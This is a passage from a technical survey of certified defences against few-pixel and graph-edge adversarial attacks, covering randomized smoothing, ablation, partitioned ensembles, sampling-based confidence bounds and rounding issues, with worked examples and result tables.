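The other reason is the noise. Certifying against added edges requires noise that adds false edges to a clean graph fairly often, so that an adversary's edge could plausibly be noise. But a graph has so many absent edges that even with a small p₊, the false edges outnumber the real ones. When Bojchevski and colleagues certified edges and attributes together, they set p₊ = 0.00002 and p₋ = 0.4 for the edges. With these settings, certifying against one deleted edge requires a vote share of 0.80, while certifying against one added edge requires 0.99998.

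The joint certificate combines every edge region with every attribute region, multiplying their masses together and their ratios together. If each of the four budgets is five, this gives 11 × 11 = 121 regions. The certified radii were modest, especially for additions.

A deletion certificate can still help against edges that an adversary has already added. If the observed graph contains at most five such edges, deleting them recovers the clean graph, so a certificate for up to five deletions proves that the smoothed classifier makes the same prediction on both graphs. Noise that only deletes edges is well suited to this use.

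Of the three models tested, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed attributes. The ranking was reversed for changed edges, with APPNP, which spreads predictions through the graph, doing best. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three was really robust, particularly to changed edges.

### Adversaries who control whole nodes

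Someone who controls an account in a social network can rewrite everything in its profile. A certificate that covers the same attack on one paper in Cora-ML could need a radius of 2,879 attributes, far larger than the averages above. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) counts changed nodes instead of changed attributes.

Their method relies on how graph networks pass messages. In each layer, a node receives messages from its neighbours, so with two layers a prediction depends only on nodes at most two steps away. The noise deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides all of a node's attributes with probability p_a. If no message from the adversary's nodes reaches the target node, the base classifier's prediction cannot change. Let Δ be the probability that at least one such message arrives. No class's probability can change by more than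 Δ, so the smoothed prediction is stable if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ.

With p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, a message from a neighbour connected by a single edge arrives with probability 0.69 × 0.206 = 0.142. A message from a node two steps away along a single path arrives with probability 0.69² × 0.206 = 0.098. A unanimous vote can therefore certify a prediction against arbitrary changes to four such neighbours or six such nodes two steps away. Extra paths weaken the guarantee, and removing some edges before classification strengthened it while accuracy stayed at about 80%. The certificate assumes that the adversary cannot influence which edges are removed and cannot add new ones.

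Scholten and colleagues found that 2,000 noisy graphs were enough on Cora-ML, and the computation took 17 seconds. More samples gave almost no benefit because Δ limits the radius no matter how high the vote share is.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) addresses adversaries that control a few nodes but can make only a limited number of changes to each. It selects each node with probability s and applies noise only to the selected nodes, which an extra column marks for the base classifier. If the adversary changes r nodes, the probability that all of them are selected is sʳ. If any of them is not selected, it appears without noise, so the noisy copy can be traced to x or x′.

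In the worst case, the vote share includes as many of these revealing copies as possible, so the certificate subtracts 1 − sʳ from the vote share. It then divides the remainder by sʳ, applies the ordinary certificate for the noise, and multiplies the result by sʳ. For example, with s = 0.81, one changed node with one deleted attribute, and the (0.01, 0.6) noise, a vote share of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.19)/0.81 = 0.815. The ordinary certificate turns this into 0.694, and multiplying by 0.81 gives a guaranteed share of 0.56.

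The required vote share in this example is 0.812, compared with 0.697 when every node receives noise, but 19% of nodes receive no noise, which helps the base classifier. For an adversary who deletes up to 40 attributes from one Cora-ML paper, the method gave better combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy than sparse noise or hiding nodes alone. However, sʳ must exceed one half, so with s = 0.81 the method can certify at most three changed nodes.

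### Repairing the noisy graph

Researchers still use smoothing to assess new graph models. For example, *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) applies it to networks that use language models, after an attack has altered the graph's edges. The paper uses 10,000 noisy graphs and 95% confidence.

*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to make stronger noise tolerable by repairing each noisy graph before classifying it. Its best method learns from node attributes which pairs of nodes are likely to be linked. It then removes the least plausible edges and adds the most plausible missing ones, choosing how many to change based on the noise level. The repair step and the network together form a new base classifier, so the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues applies unchanged.

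The table gives certified accuracy when the adversary may change 20 edges. The noise is (0, 0.8) for deletions and (0.2, 0.6) for additions. Citeseer and PubMed are also citation graphs.

| Graph and attack | Sparse noise alone | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 20 deletions | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Cora-ML, 20 deletions | 48.8% | 61.4% |
| PubMed, 20 deletions | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Citeseer, 20 additions | 14.7% | 70.9% |
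| Cora-ML, 20 additions | 14.0% | 71.2% |
| PubMed, 20 additions | Out of memory | 80.0% |

With p₊ = 0.2, the noise adds about 560 false links to each Cora-ML paper. Certifying a prediction then requires a vote share of only 0.667 against one added edge and about 0.978 against twenty, but without repair the network does no better than guessing among the seven topics.

The repaired results for additions are less impressive than they look. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy is the same for 20 added edges as for none, probably because the classifier relies mostly on the attributes. The adversary in this experiment cannot change the attributes, which also guide the repair. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair helps less when attributes are missing or uninformative.

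Their highest figures also use a filter that discards low-confidence votes. The table leaves these figures out because the proof for the filter fails. The proof uses each region's probability from before filtering, although the filter may remove more copies from one region than from another. Suppose the noise keeps a single bit with probability 0.8, the base classifier returns the winning class when the bit is unchanged and a rival when it is flipped, and the filter discards half of the copies with a flipped bit. At x, the winning class gets 0.8/0.9 = 0.889 of the remaining votes, which exceeds the required 0.875. At x′, it gets only 0.2/0.6 = 0.333 and loses.

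GNNCert, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses deterministic voting instead of random noise. It divides the edges among several smaller graphs by a fixed rule and takes a vote over their predictions, so each added or deleted edge affects only one vote. With 20 smaller graphs, Lai and colleagues measured 68.3% ordinary accuracy on Cora-ML and 65.1% certified accuracy against seven added or deleted edges. Adding their repair step raised these figures to 77.0% and 74.2%. At ten edges, certified accuracy was below 8% with or without repair, because ten changed votes can overturn even a unanimous result.

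More votes allow larger radii if the graph has enough edges to divide. Lai and colleagues also tested AGNNCert, a 2025 extension by Li and Wang, on an Amazon product graph with 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges. With 100 smaller graphs, it had 84.2% ordinary accuracy and 83.0% certified accuracy against 30 changed edges. Training and testing together took just under an hour.

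## Hiding coordinates instead of randomising them

Replacement noise and bit flips mix false values with true ones without marking which are false. Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, released a few months after the paper by Lee and colleagues, instead gives the base classifier a few unchanged coordinates and replaces all the others with a special symbol that marks them as missing.

### Why hiding gives a certificate

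A noisy copy keeps the values of k of the d coordinates, chosen uniformly at random, and replaces the rest with the "missing" symbol.

Suppose x′ differs from x in r coordinates, and keep the same k randomly chosen coordinates visible in both inputs. Then f can give different answers only if at least one of the r changed coordinates is visible, because otherwise the two masked inputs are identical.

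Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of d. Of these choices, C(d − r, k) avoid all the changed coordinates, so at least one of them is visible with probability

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote, so the prediction is stable if the winning class's share p is above 0.5 + Δ.

With five coordinates and k = 2, for example, there are ten possible pairs. One changed coordinate appears in four of them, so Δ is 0.4 and the required vote share is 0.9. Two changed coordinates affect seven pairs, and no vote share is high enough to certify the prediction against both changes.

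The argument does not depend on the coordinates' values, so it applies to continuous grey levels and to sums of money with no upper limit. Replacement noise fits neither, because it requires a finite list of permitted values. The argument also requires no sorting of regions, so a single fraction replaces the four-day computation for ImageNet.

For a 784-pixel digit with 45 visible pixels, the requirements are as follows.

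| Changed pixels r | Δ | Required vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | Impossible |

At r = 12, an adversary can affect more than half the votes, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. No base classifier can therefore certify beyond r = 11 at this setting. For long inputs, this limit is roughly 0.69 × d/k, so doubling it requires halving k, the number of visible coordinates.

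### Results on images

Levine and Feizi trained a small convolutional network on ablated MNIST digits for each of twenty values of k. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image and 95% confidence. In the table, the median certified radius counts a misclassified image as below zero, and the last column gives the upper bound that follows from Δ.

| Visible pixels k | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
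|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With 20 visible pixels, the certificate could in principle cover 26 changes, but the network's predictions vary too much from one copy to the next. With 100 visible pixels, the predictions are very consistent, but the largest radius the certificate can reach is smaller. The best median radius, 8 pixels, comes from keeping 45 pixels visible. The network still recognises digits reliably at that setting, even though under 6% of the image is visible.

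They also attacked the k = 45 classifier with the Pointwise attack, an existing black-box method. It had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence, although that defence was more accurate (99.0% against 96.7%). The test covered only 275 images because each query required 10,000 runs of the network. The result is an upper bound on robustness, and perhaps a loose one, since Chen and colleagues found that randomness in a defence can stop an attack from finding altered inputs that fool the classifier. The true median is between 8 and 31.

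Colour photographs are harder. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave 78.3% accuracy and a median certified radius of 7. Keeping 150 raised accuracy to 85.2% but lowered the median to 4, the largest radius that can be certified with that many pixels kept. The same type of network classifies 93.0% of complete images correctly.

The base classifier also overfitted, which was unexpected because it would hardly ever have received the same ablated image twice. At k = 75 it classified 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. A larger network narrowed the gap by about a percentage point. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, and recovers more when less of the image is visible. At k = 25 the base classifier was right on 57.7% of ablated test images, and the smoothed classifier was right on 68.4% of complete ones.

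For ImageNet, the test used 400 pictures of 50,176 pixels each.

| Visible pixels k | Accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correctly classified images | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

The headline result is the median of 16 pixels at k = 1,000. Among correctly classified images, the median is one pixel below the ceiling, so the votes on at least half of them are close to unanimous. The overall median is lower because the classifier misclassifies or abstains on 39% of the images. At k = 500, errors and abstentions make up nearly half the test set, and the overall median falls to zero even though typical certificates are twice as large. A more accurate base classifier would therefore help more here than a tighter bound.

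### Representing "missing"

A standard image network takes a number for every pixel and has no input that means "nothing here". If hidden pixels were set to black, the network couldn't distinguish them from pixels that really are black. Levine and Feizi give each grey pixel two numbers, its brightness s and the complement 1 − s. White is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5), while a hidden pixel is (0, 0). The two numbers add up to one for every real shade, so no real pixel has the same encoding as a hidden one. For colour images, the same method uses six channels instead of three.

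The proof does not depend on this encoding. If hidden pixels can look like visible ones, some distinct copies become identical, which only reduces the differences f can respond to. The encoding does affect accuracy, but only slightly. When hidden pixels took the average brightness of the training set, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median radius fell from 8 to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by half a point and the median radius stayed at 7. The average shade on MNIST is a dark grey that few real pixels have, so the network can still detect which pixels are hidden.

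### Masking compared with replacement

Levine and Feizi compared their medians of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet with the medians of 4 and 1 implied by Lee and colleagues' results. When Levine and Feizi repeated their certification with Lee and colleagues' 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, both of their own medians stayed the same.

The MNIST results are reasonably comparable because a grey pixel has only one channel, so both papers count the same thing, although Lee and colleagues rounded the digits to black and white while the ablation experiment kept the grey levels. On ImageNet, ablation certifies half the pictures against changes to sixteen pixels, while replacement noise certifies 33.8% against a change to one colour channel. The gap is wider when both are counted in whole pixels, because each pixel has three channels.

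To explain the gap, Levine and Feizi measured how much a noisy copy reveals about the original. They treated each of the 150,528 colour channels of an ImageNet picture as a coordinate with 256 values, and compared the two schemes at settings that require the same vote share. Replacement noise with keep probability 0.1 requires a vote share of 0.596 to certify robustness to one changed channel. Ablation requires the same share when it keeps 14,521 channels, or 9.6% of them.

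Each visible channel gives 8 bits, so an ablated copy carries 8 × 14,521 = 116,168 bits. A copy with replacement noise contains slightly more original values on average, but the reader of the copy doesn't know where they are. The information per channel is

8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂(0.9/255) ≈ 0.336 bits,

which comes to about 50,590 bits for the whole picture. Both figures assume that all values are equally likely and independent of each other. In a photograph they are neither, and a classifier can often spot a false value because it clashes with its neighbours, so the factor of two is an illustration and not a measurement.

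### A theorem that seems to favour replacement

Chen and colleagues proved a result that appears to contradict this. For any given vote share, replacement noise certifies a radius at least as large as masking does with the same keep probability α. Their version of masking hides each coordinate independently, which gives Δ = 1 − (1 − α)ʳ. For eight changes to a digit with 45 of 784 pixels visible, this Δ is 0.377, compared with 0.378 when k is fixed.

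Here are the requirements for 256 values and α = 0.1.

| Changed coordinates r | Required vote share, masking | Required vote share, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | 0.5965 |
| 3 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 0.949 |
| 7 | Impossible | 0.987 |

Building replacement noise out of masking shows why. Each coordinate is hidden with some probability m, and every hidden coordinate is then filled with a value drawn at random from all 256. The fill restores the original value one time in 256, so changing nine coordinates in ten requires m = 0.9 × 256/255 ≈ 0.9035.

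Any classifier of refilled copies can also be used on masked copies by refilling the hidden coordinates first. The refilled certificate is therefore at least as strong as the masked one, for the same reason that rounding could not weaken the Gaussian certificate. Hiding 90.35% of the coordinates also gives a stronger certificate than hiding 90%, and for one changed coordinate, this accounts for the whole difference between 0.6000 and 0.5965.

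Both results can be true because the theorem compares the schemes at a fixed vote share. It identifies which scheme has the lower requirement, while the information argument concerns how well a real classifier can vote under each scheme. Refilling makes the classifier's task harder.

An example shows how the two effects oppose each other. Suppose images have three pixels, all white in one class and all black in the other, and we hide each pixel with probability 0.8. With probability 0.488, at least one pixel stays visible and the classifier classifies the image correctly. Otherwise it picks a class at random. The correct class's vote share is 0.488 + 0.256 = 0.744, which exceeds the 0.7 needed to certify robustness to one changed pixel.

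If each hidden pixel is instead filled with black or white at random, every pixel keeps its colour with probability 0.6, and the required vote share drops from 0.7 to 0.667. But the classifier can no longer distinguish surviving pixels from random ones, so the best it can do is follow the majority colour, which gives a vote share of 0.648. This is below 0.667, so random replacement fails to certify a prediction that masking certifies.

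The same thing happens on a larger scale with handwritten digits. Lee and colleagues' setting for black-and-white pixels, α = 0.8, amounts to hiding 40% of the image and making each hidden pixel black or white with equal probability. Ablation works best on digits when it hides 94%. Randomly refilling that many pixels would leave each one with its original colour only 53% of the time, so the digit would be barely recognisable. Ablation is useless when it hides only 40%, because one changed pixel can then affect 60% of the votes. Comparing the schemes at the same keep probability therefore puts one of them at a setting that doesn't suit it.

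Chen and colleagues acknowledge that replacement can give a smaller radius if the classifier's vote share is lower, and in their text experiments masking did better for two of the four language models. On the word lists of Cora-ML, the two schemes had nearly the same average radius, about two. With 20% of the entries visible, masking can certify at most three changes, so it was close to its limit there.

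### Is the ablation bound loose?

Bojchevski and colleagues write that ablation certificates "sacrifice tightness to gain computational efficiency". One can check this with their own method by grouping the ablated copies by likelihood ratio, finding the worst-case classifier, and comparing its vote share at x′ with the ablation bound, p − Δ.

Any particular choice of k coordinates has probability 1/C(d, k), whether the input is x or x′. There are therefore only three groups.

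| Ablated copies | Clean mass | Altered mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at least one changed coordinate, with its value in x | Δ | 0 | Infinite |
| Show no changed coordinate | 1 − Δ | 1 − Δ | 1 |
| Show at least one changed coordinate, with its value in x′ | 0 | Δ | 0 |

The worst classifier returns the class throughout the top row, then on as much of the middle row as it needs to reach p. At x′ it loses everything in the top row and keeps the rest, so

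ρ(p) = p − Δ, or zero if p is below Δ.

This is the bound that Levine and Feizi had derived without looking for the worst classifier. No bound that uses only the vote share can be tighter, so the statement that it is loose is wrong in that sense. The three groups have the same structure as the overlapping cubes of uniform noise, with Δ in place of V. They also match the special case in which the noise can delete ones but never add any, where Bojchevski and colleagues treat their certificate as exact.

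Jia and colleagues formally proved the tightness for the single most likely class, as part of work on certificates for the k most likely classes. They found one small gap, which is that a deterministic base classifier's vote share must be a whole multiple of 1/C(d, k), so an estimate of p can safely be rounded up to the next multiple. For 45 out of 784 pixels, C(d, k) is about 4 × 10⁷³, so the rounding has no practical effect.

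The bound p − Δ is tight only if the "missing" symbol differs from every real value. If hidden pixels are grey and a changed pixel was originally grey, some copies from the top row also arise from x′, and the true worst case is slightly higher than p − Δ.

The 2019 experiments also used a stricter test than necessary, the one-half rule, which ignores how the losing votes are divided. Since the winner can lose at most Δ and a rival can gain at most Δ, a prediction is stable if the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2Δ. With 25 visible pixels and ten changes, Δ is 0.278. A digit with 70% of the votes fails the one-half rule, which requires 77.8%. But if its closest rival has 10%, its lead of 60 points exceeds the necessary 55.6, so the prediction is stable.

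*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* compares the original procedure with that of Jia and colleagues, which uses the runner-up's votes. The median radius rises from 8 to 10 pixels on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10. This gain probably comes from the runner-up's votes and the smaller values of k that they make worthwhile. Rounding at the 73rd decimal place is too small to explain a difference of two or three pixels.

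### Fixed blocks of features

Random ablation hides a different set of coordinates each time, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd fix the sets in advance. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the features into T non-overlapping blocks and trains a separate model on each block. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes. GNNCert follows the same principle but divides the edges of a graph.

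A changed feature belongs to one block, so it can alter one vote. The most damaging alteration moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If 60 models vote 45 to 9, with the other six votes scattered, then 18 changed features can produce a 27–27 tie. The certified radius is 18 or 17, depending on who wins ties. Everything in the formula is a count, so there is no sampling and no confidence level.

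The partitioned ensemble's guarantee also covers the training data. If a feature comes from a single sensor, an attacker who controls that sensor may corrupt every training row as well as the test input. Ablation does not protect against this, because its base classifier has learned from corrupted data. In the partitioned ensemble, the attack compromises one of the T models, and a feature altered in both the training data and the test input counts once. The basic certificate holds only if the labels are genuine.

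This rule makes no use of votes for third-placed classes. The ensemble can use them by holding a run-off between the two classes with the most votes, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. To change the result, an attacker must then either overturn the run-off or push the winner out of the top two, and the certified radius is the largest number of changes for which neither is possible. In one example with four models, the run-off raises the radius from 0 to 1.

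| Data and number of features | Blocks, simple vote | Blocks, run-off | Ablation, original | Ablation, Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 pixels | 11 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| MNIST, 784 pixels | 9 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Weather, 128 features | 4 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Ames house prices, 352 features | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |

These are median certified radii at each method's best setting. The 13-pixel median, with 62.4% accuracy, is for CIFAR-10, not MNIST as stated earlier. The largest median for MNIST is 12 pixels, with 87.2% accuracy. The last two rows are for predicting a temperature to within 3 °C and a price to within 15%.

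Accuracy falls as the certified radius rises, so it helps to compare the methods at the same median radius. At a median of 10 pixels, the ensemble classified 75.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and ablation 64.7%. On MNIST the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. The tabular comparison is less even, because the ensemble used boosted decision trees while ablation used linear models, but the ensemble stayed ahead even when limited to linear models.

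The bound for fixed blocks is worse, so it is not obvious why they should do better. With 60 blocks, each model receives about 13 of MNIST's 784 pixels, and changing ten pixels can alter 10/60 = 16.7% of the votes. Random ablation with 13 visible pixels gives Δ = 15.5%, because several changed pixels sometimes appear in the same copy and alter only one vote. An attacker who knows the blocks can avoid this overlap by changing one pixel in each of ten blocks.

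The advantage has to come from the classifiers. Each model always sees the same pixels and can specialise in them, whereas the base classifier for ablation must handle any of a huge number of subsets. Neighbouring pixels are nearly redundant, so Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each block evenly across the image, which raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST compared with random blocks. On tabular data, where the order of the features has no meaning, no such arrangement helped consistently.

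Partitioning also has a drawback that random ablation avoids. If the right answer depends on whether two features agree, and they fall into different blocks, none of the models can learn that relationship. Overlapping blocks would restore some of these combinations, but finding the largest valid radius then becomes computationally hard in general. Overlapping blocks also did only marginally better than random ones and often worse than evenly spread ones.

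At prediction time, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds with 115 models, compared with 5.4 seconds with ablation's 100,000 copies. On MNIST it took 2.9 milliseconds instead of 0.68 seconds. Training on a single machine took about ten times as long as for ablation at these settings, although the models are independent and can train in parallel. On the tabular data, training was also faster than for ablation, by factors of 18 and 60, because boosted trees are quick to fit.

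At larger radii the blocks become very small. With 180 models on CIFAR-10, each model receives five or six pixels, and the ensemble still certified 41.6% of images against any 24 changed pixels. Ablation certified 37.3% with the runner-up rule and 29.0% without it. All these methods allow the attacker to pick pixels anywhere, which lowers the certified accuracy when the real threat is a sticker. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 by 5 square by keeping bands of adjacent pixels, compared with at most 36.4% for scattered ablation.

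### Recent results on images

Recent progress against few-pixel attacks on images has come largely from verifying a single network directly, without votes. FocusBranch, a verifier that Deng and colleagues released in November 2026, has the strongest results.

Their method sorts the possible attacks by where the changed pixels fall. Suppose an attacker may change four pixels of an eight-pixel image. One case might contain every attack that changes at most two pixels outside the set {1, 3, 7, 8}. The verifier computes a lower bound on the winning class's lead that holds for every image in that case. A positive bound rules out all those attacks at once. Otherwise, the verifier divides the case into smaller ones, either by shrinking the set or by fixing the position of one more changed pixel. When a case can't be divided further, an exact solver searches it for a successful attack. Before starting,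 the program samples cases of different kinds to estimate which starting point will take the least time.

FocusBranch's success rates can't be compared directly with the results for ablation, because they are shares of candidate cases, not certified accuracies. At five pixels, the verifier took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. But its guarantee has no sampling error and applies to an ordinary network that receives the whole picture, so the user doesn't lose accuracy by hiding nine tenths of the picture.

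## From sampled votes to a valid certificate

Experiments with neural networks estimate the vote share p from a random sample of noisy copies. The winning class's share of the sample may exceed p by chance, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound on p.

### Choosing a class and bounding its share

Many of the experiments described so far follow a procedure from Cohen and colleagues. It runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and picks the most common class. It then runs the classifier on 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower bound on the class's true share that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it to compute a certified radius and returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains, returning neither.

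The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the class. The bound is the smallest share that would produce 99,000 or more votes at least 0.1% of the time, which is about 0.989. At the same 99% vote share, the bound drops to 0.976 for 1,000 copies and 0.911 for 100.

The fresh copies are needed because choosing a class and certifying it from the same votes makes a false certificate more likely. If two classes each have a true share of exactly one half, either could get enough votes by luck to look like a clear winner, so choosing the class after the count doubles the chance of a false certificate. Choosing the wrong class from the first 100 copies does little harm, because its share of the second sample will almost always be too low to certify, and the procedure will abstain.

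The 0.1% chance of error applies to each input separately, so in a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be false on average. Published certified accuracies are therefore estimates, although Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this makes a negligible difference.

### The sampling ceiling

A class with share s wins all n votes with probability sⁿ. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound on the share is the value of s for which sⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 votes this gives the 0.99993 mentioned earlier, and no base classifier can get a higher bound, even one that returns the same class on every input. For Gaussian noise, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

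This ceiling explains the zeros in Lee and colleagues' ImageNet results. For each α in the table below, the zeros begin at the first radius that requires a vote share above 0.99993.

| α | First radius with 0% certified accuracy | Required vote share | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.999988 | 600,000 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.999989 | 620,000 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.999979 | 330,000 |

The zeros therefore don't measure how stable the networks are at these radii. With more copies, some of the images might have received certificates.

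More sampling would not raise the upper limit on ablation's radius, which applies even to a true vote share of 1.

### The certificate describes the exact vote

The certificate concerns g itself, while a deployed system can only approximate g by taking a vote over a limited number of copies.

Cohen and colleagues give a separate procedure for making predictions. It returns the most common class only if a fair coin would rarely split the votes for the top two classes so unevenly, and otherwise abstains. For example, it abstains if 100 copies give 60 votes to one class and 30 to another, but returns the first class if 1,000 copies give 600 and 300. The chance that it returns a class other than g's is at most 0.1%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds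 for a certificate.

An adversary can exploit the difference between g and the sampled vote. With the single-bit noise at α = 0.8 and a clean vote share of 0.88, the certificate guarantees that the winning class keeps at least 0.52 of the exact vote when the bit is flipped, so g's answer stays the same. But if the share falls to 0.52, the prediction procedure with 100 copies abstains more than 99% of the time. A simple majority of 100 copies would choose the other class about 31% of the time.

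Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a margin to prevent this. For the single bit, guaranteeing a vote share of 0.6 after the attack raises the share required before it from 0.875 to 0.9. With 1,000 copies, the prediction procedure would then abstain on the altered input about once in a thousand attempts.

### Bounding every class at once

The one-half rule needs only one bound, while the sharper rule for several classes needs a bound on each class, and these bounds must hold simultaneously. Jia and colleagues divide the 0.1% chance of error equally among the classes. With 1,000 classes, each bound can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

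This extra caution matters most when the vote is nearly unanimous. With 100,000 copies, the highest possible lower bound falls from 0.99993 to 0.99986, and the largest certifiable Gaussian radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The effect is small at ordinary vote shares. For example, the lower bound for a class with 45% of the votes falls by less than 0.003.

The sharper rule therefore helps when the votes that don't go to the winning class are split among several other classes. With only two classes, the winner's share determines the other's, so bounding both doesn't improve the certificate.

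Jia and colleagues applied both rules to the same ablated networks. On ImageNet, the sharper rule raised certified accuracy from 60.2% to 63.4% for one changed pixel and from 58.6% to 60.8% for five. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% for one pixel and from 61.0% to 63.6% for five.

### Keeping a label among the top k

Search engines and image-recognition services often return several answers, so it may be enough for the correct label to stay among the top k. Jia and colleagues derive a certificate for this case under ablation. (Here k is the number of labels returned, not the number of visible pixels.)

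Let p be the lower bound on the correct label's vote share. Take the k rivals with the highest upper bounds, and let S_t be the sum of the t smallest of those k bounds. The label stays among the top k after r changes if

p − Δ > (S_t + Δ)/t for at least one t from 1 to k.

The left side, p − Δ, is the fewest votes the label can have after the attack. To push the label out of the top k, the adversary needs k rivals with at least as many votes. Any t rivals can gain at most Δ in total, so the one with the fewest votes ends with no more than their average, which is at most (S_t + Δ)/t. If this bound is below p − Δ, at least one of the k rivals has fewer votes than the label.

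For example, suppose the label has 28% of the votes and its three strongest rivals have 25%, 15% and 10%. If 1,000 of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels are visible and the adversary changes five, Δ is 0.096, so the label keeps at least 0.184 of the votes. With k = 3, the test fails for t = 1 because the adversary could raise the third rival from 0.10 to 0.196. It succeeds for t = 2 because the second and third rivals can average at most 0.173. The adversary can therefore lift one of them past the label but not both, and the label stays in the top three. The label has no certificate for first place, since it leads the runner-up by only 0.03.

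For k = 1 the radius is tight. For larger k, Jia and colleagues prove only that nobody can certify more than one additional pixel from the same vote-share bounds, so they call the result "almost" tight. To prove full tightness, they would need to construct a base classifier for which the label ties with or falls behind k rivals after r + 1 changes. This construction requires sets of noisy copies with exact total probabilities. Gaussian noise is continuous, so suitable sets always exist. Ablation produces a finite number of equally likely copies, so the available totals may fall slightly short of the target. Jia and colleagues therefore construct a counterexample only for r + 2 changes.

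On ImageNet, the method achieved 69.2% certified top-3 accuracy against five changed pixels, compared with 60.8% for the top label. Gaussian noise with an earlier top-k certificate reached 9.0%. On CIFAR-10, ablation reached 78.0% for the top three labels and 63.6% for the top one. The tests used 500 images from each dataset and 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

### Rounding errors

The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the computer's arithmetic. If rounding makes the required vote share slightly too low, the certificate may be false.

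Lee and colleagues avoided logarithms in their ImageNet calculation because the total rounding error, though probably harmless, would have no proven limit. At α = 0.2, the natural logarithm of a typical noisy copy's probability is about −743,000. A double-precision number has about 16 significant digits, which leaves about ten after the decimal point, so rounding the logarithm can change the probability by up to 6 parts in 100 billion. The algorithm also needs logarithms of enormous factorials and adds up hundreds of thousands of terms, which can add more error.

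The exact integers they used instead leave only one inexact step, a division that rounds up to a whole number of noisy copies. This rounding would be crude for one bit, which has only two possible copies, but it is negligible for a 784-pixel digit at α = 0.8, where no single copy has a probability above 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. Interval arithmetic, which rounds every step in the safe direction, would also work, although Lee and colleagues consider large integers necessary. Exact arithmetic takes little computation in the shorter calculation by Bojchevski and colleagues, because the probabilities of its few regions are fractions of a few dozen digits.

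Additive noise has a more general problem, because the proofs assume real numbers and computers store only some of them. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits. Adding noise to 0 can produce 0.012, but adding noise to 1 cannot, because the noise would have to be −0.988, which the computer rounds to −0.99, giving 0.01. A base classifier that checks the third decimal place can therefore sometimes tell which input it received, even though the Gaussian certificate assumes that both inputs could have produced the same noisy copy. Real computers keep more digits, but their numbers are also more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. A trained network is unlikely to use this information, but a classifier-agnostic certificate is supposed to hold for every base classifier.

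Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to a precedent in differential privacy, which adds noise to protect personal data. Researchers in that field began to study rounding problems and floating-point attacks when they examined how practical systems worked. Replacement noise and ablation avoid this particular leak because they copy, replace or hide values without adding anything to them.

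### Using fewer noisy copies

The standard procedure uses 100,000 noisy copies even when a few dozen would be enough. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) improves both the confidence interval and the rule for when to stop sampling.

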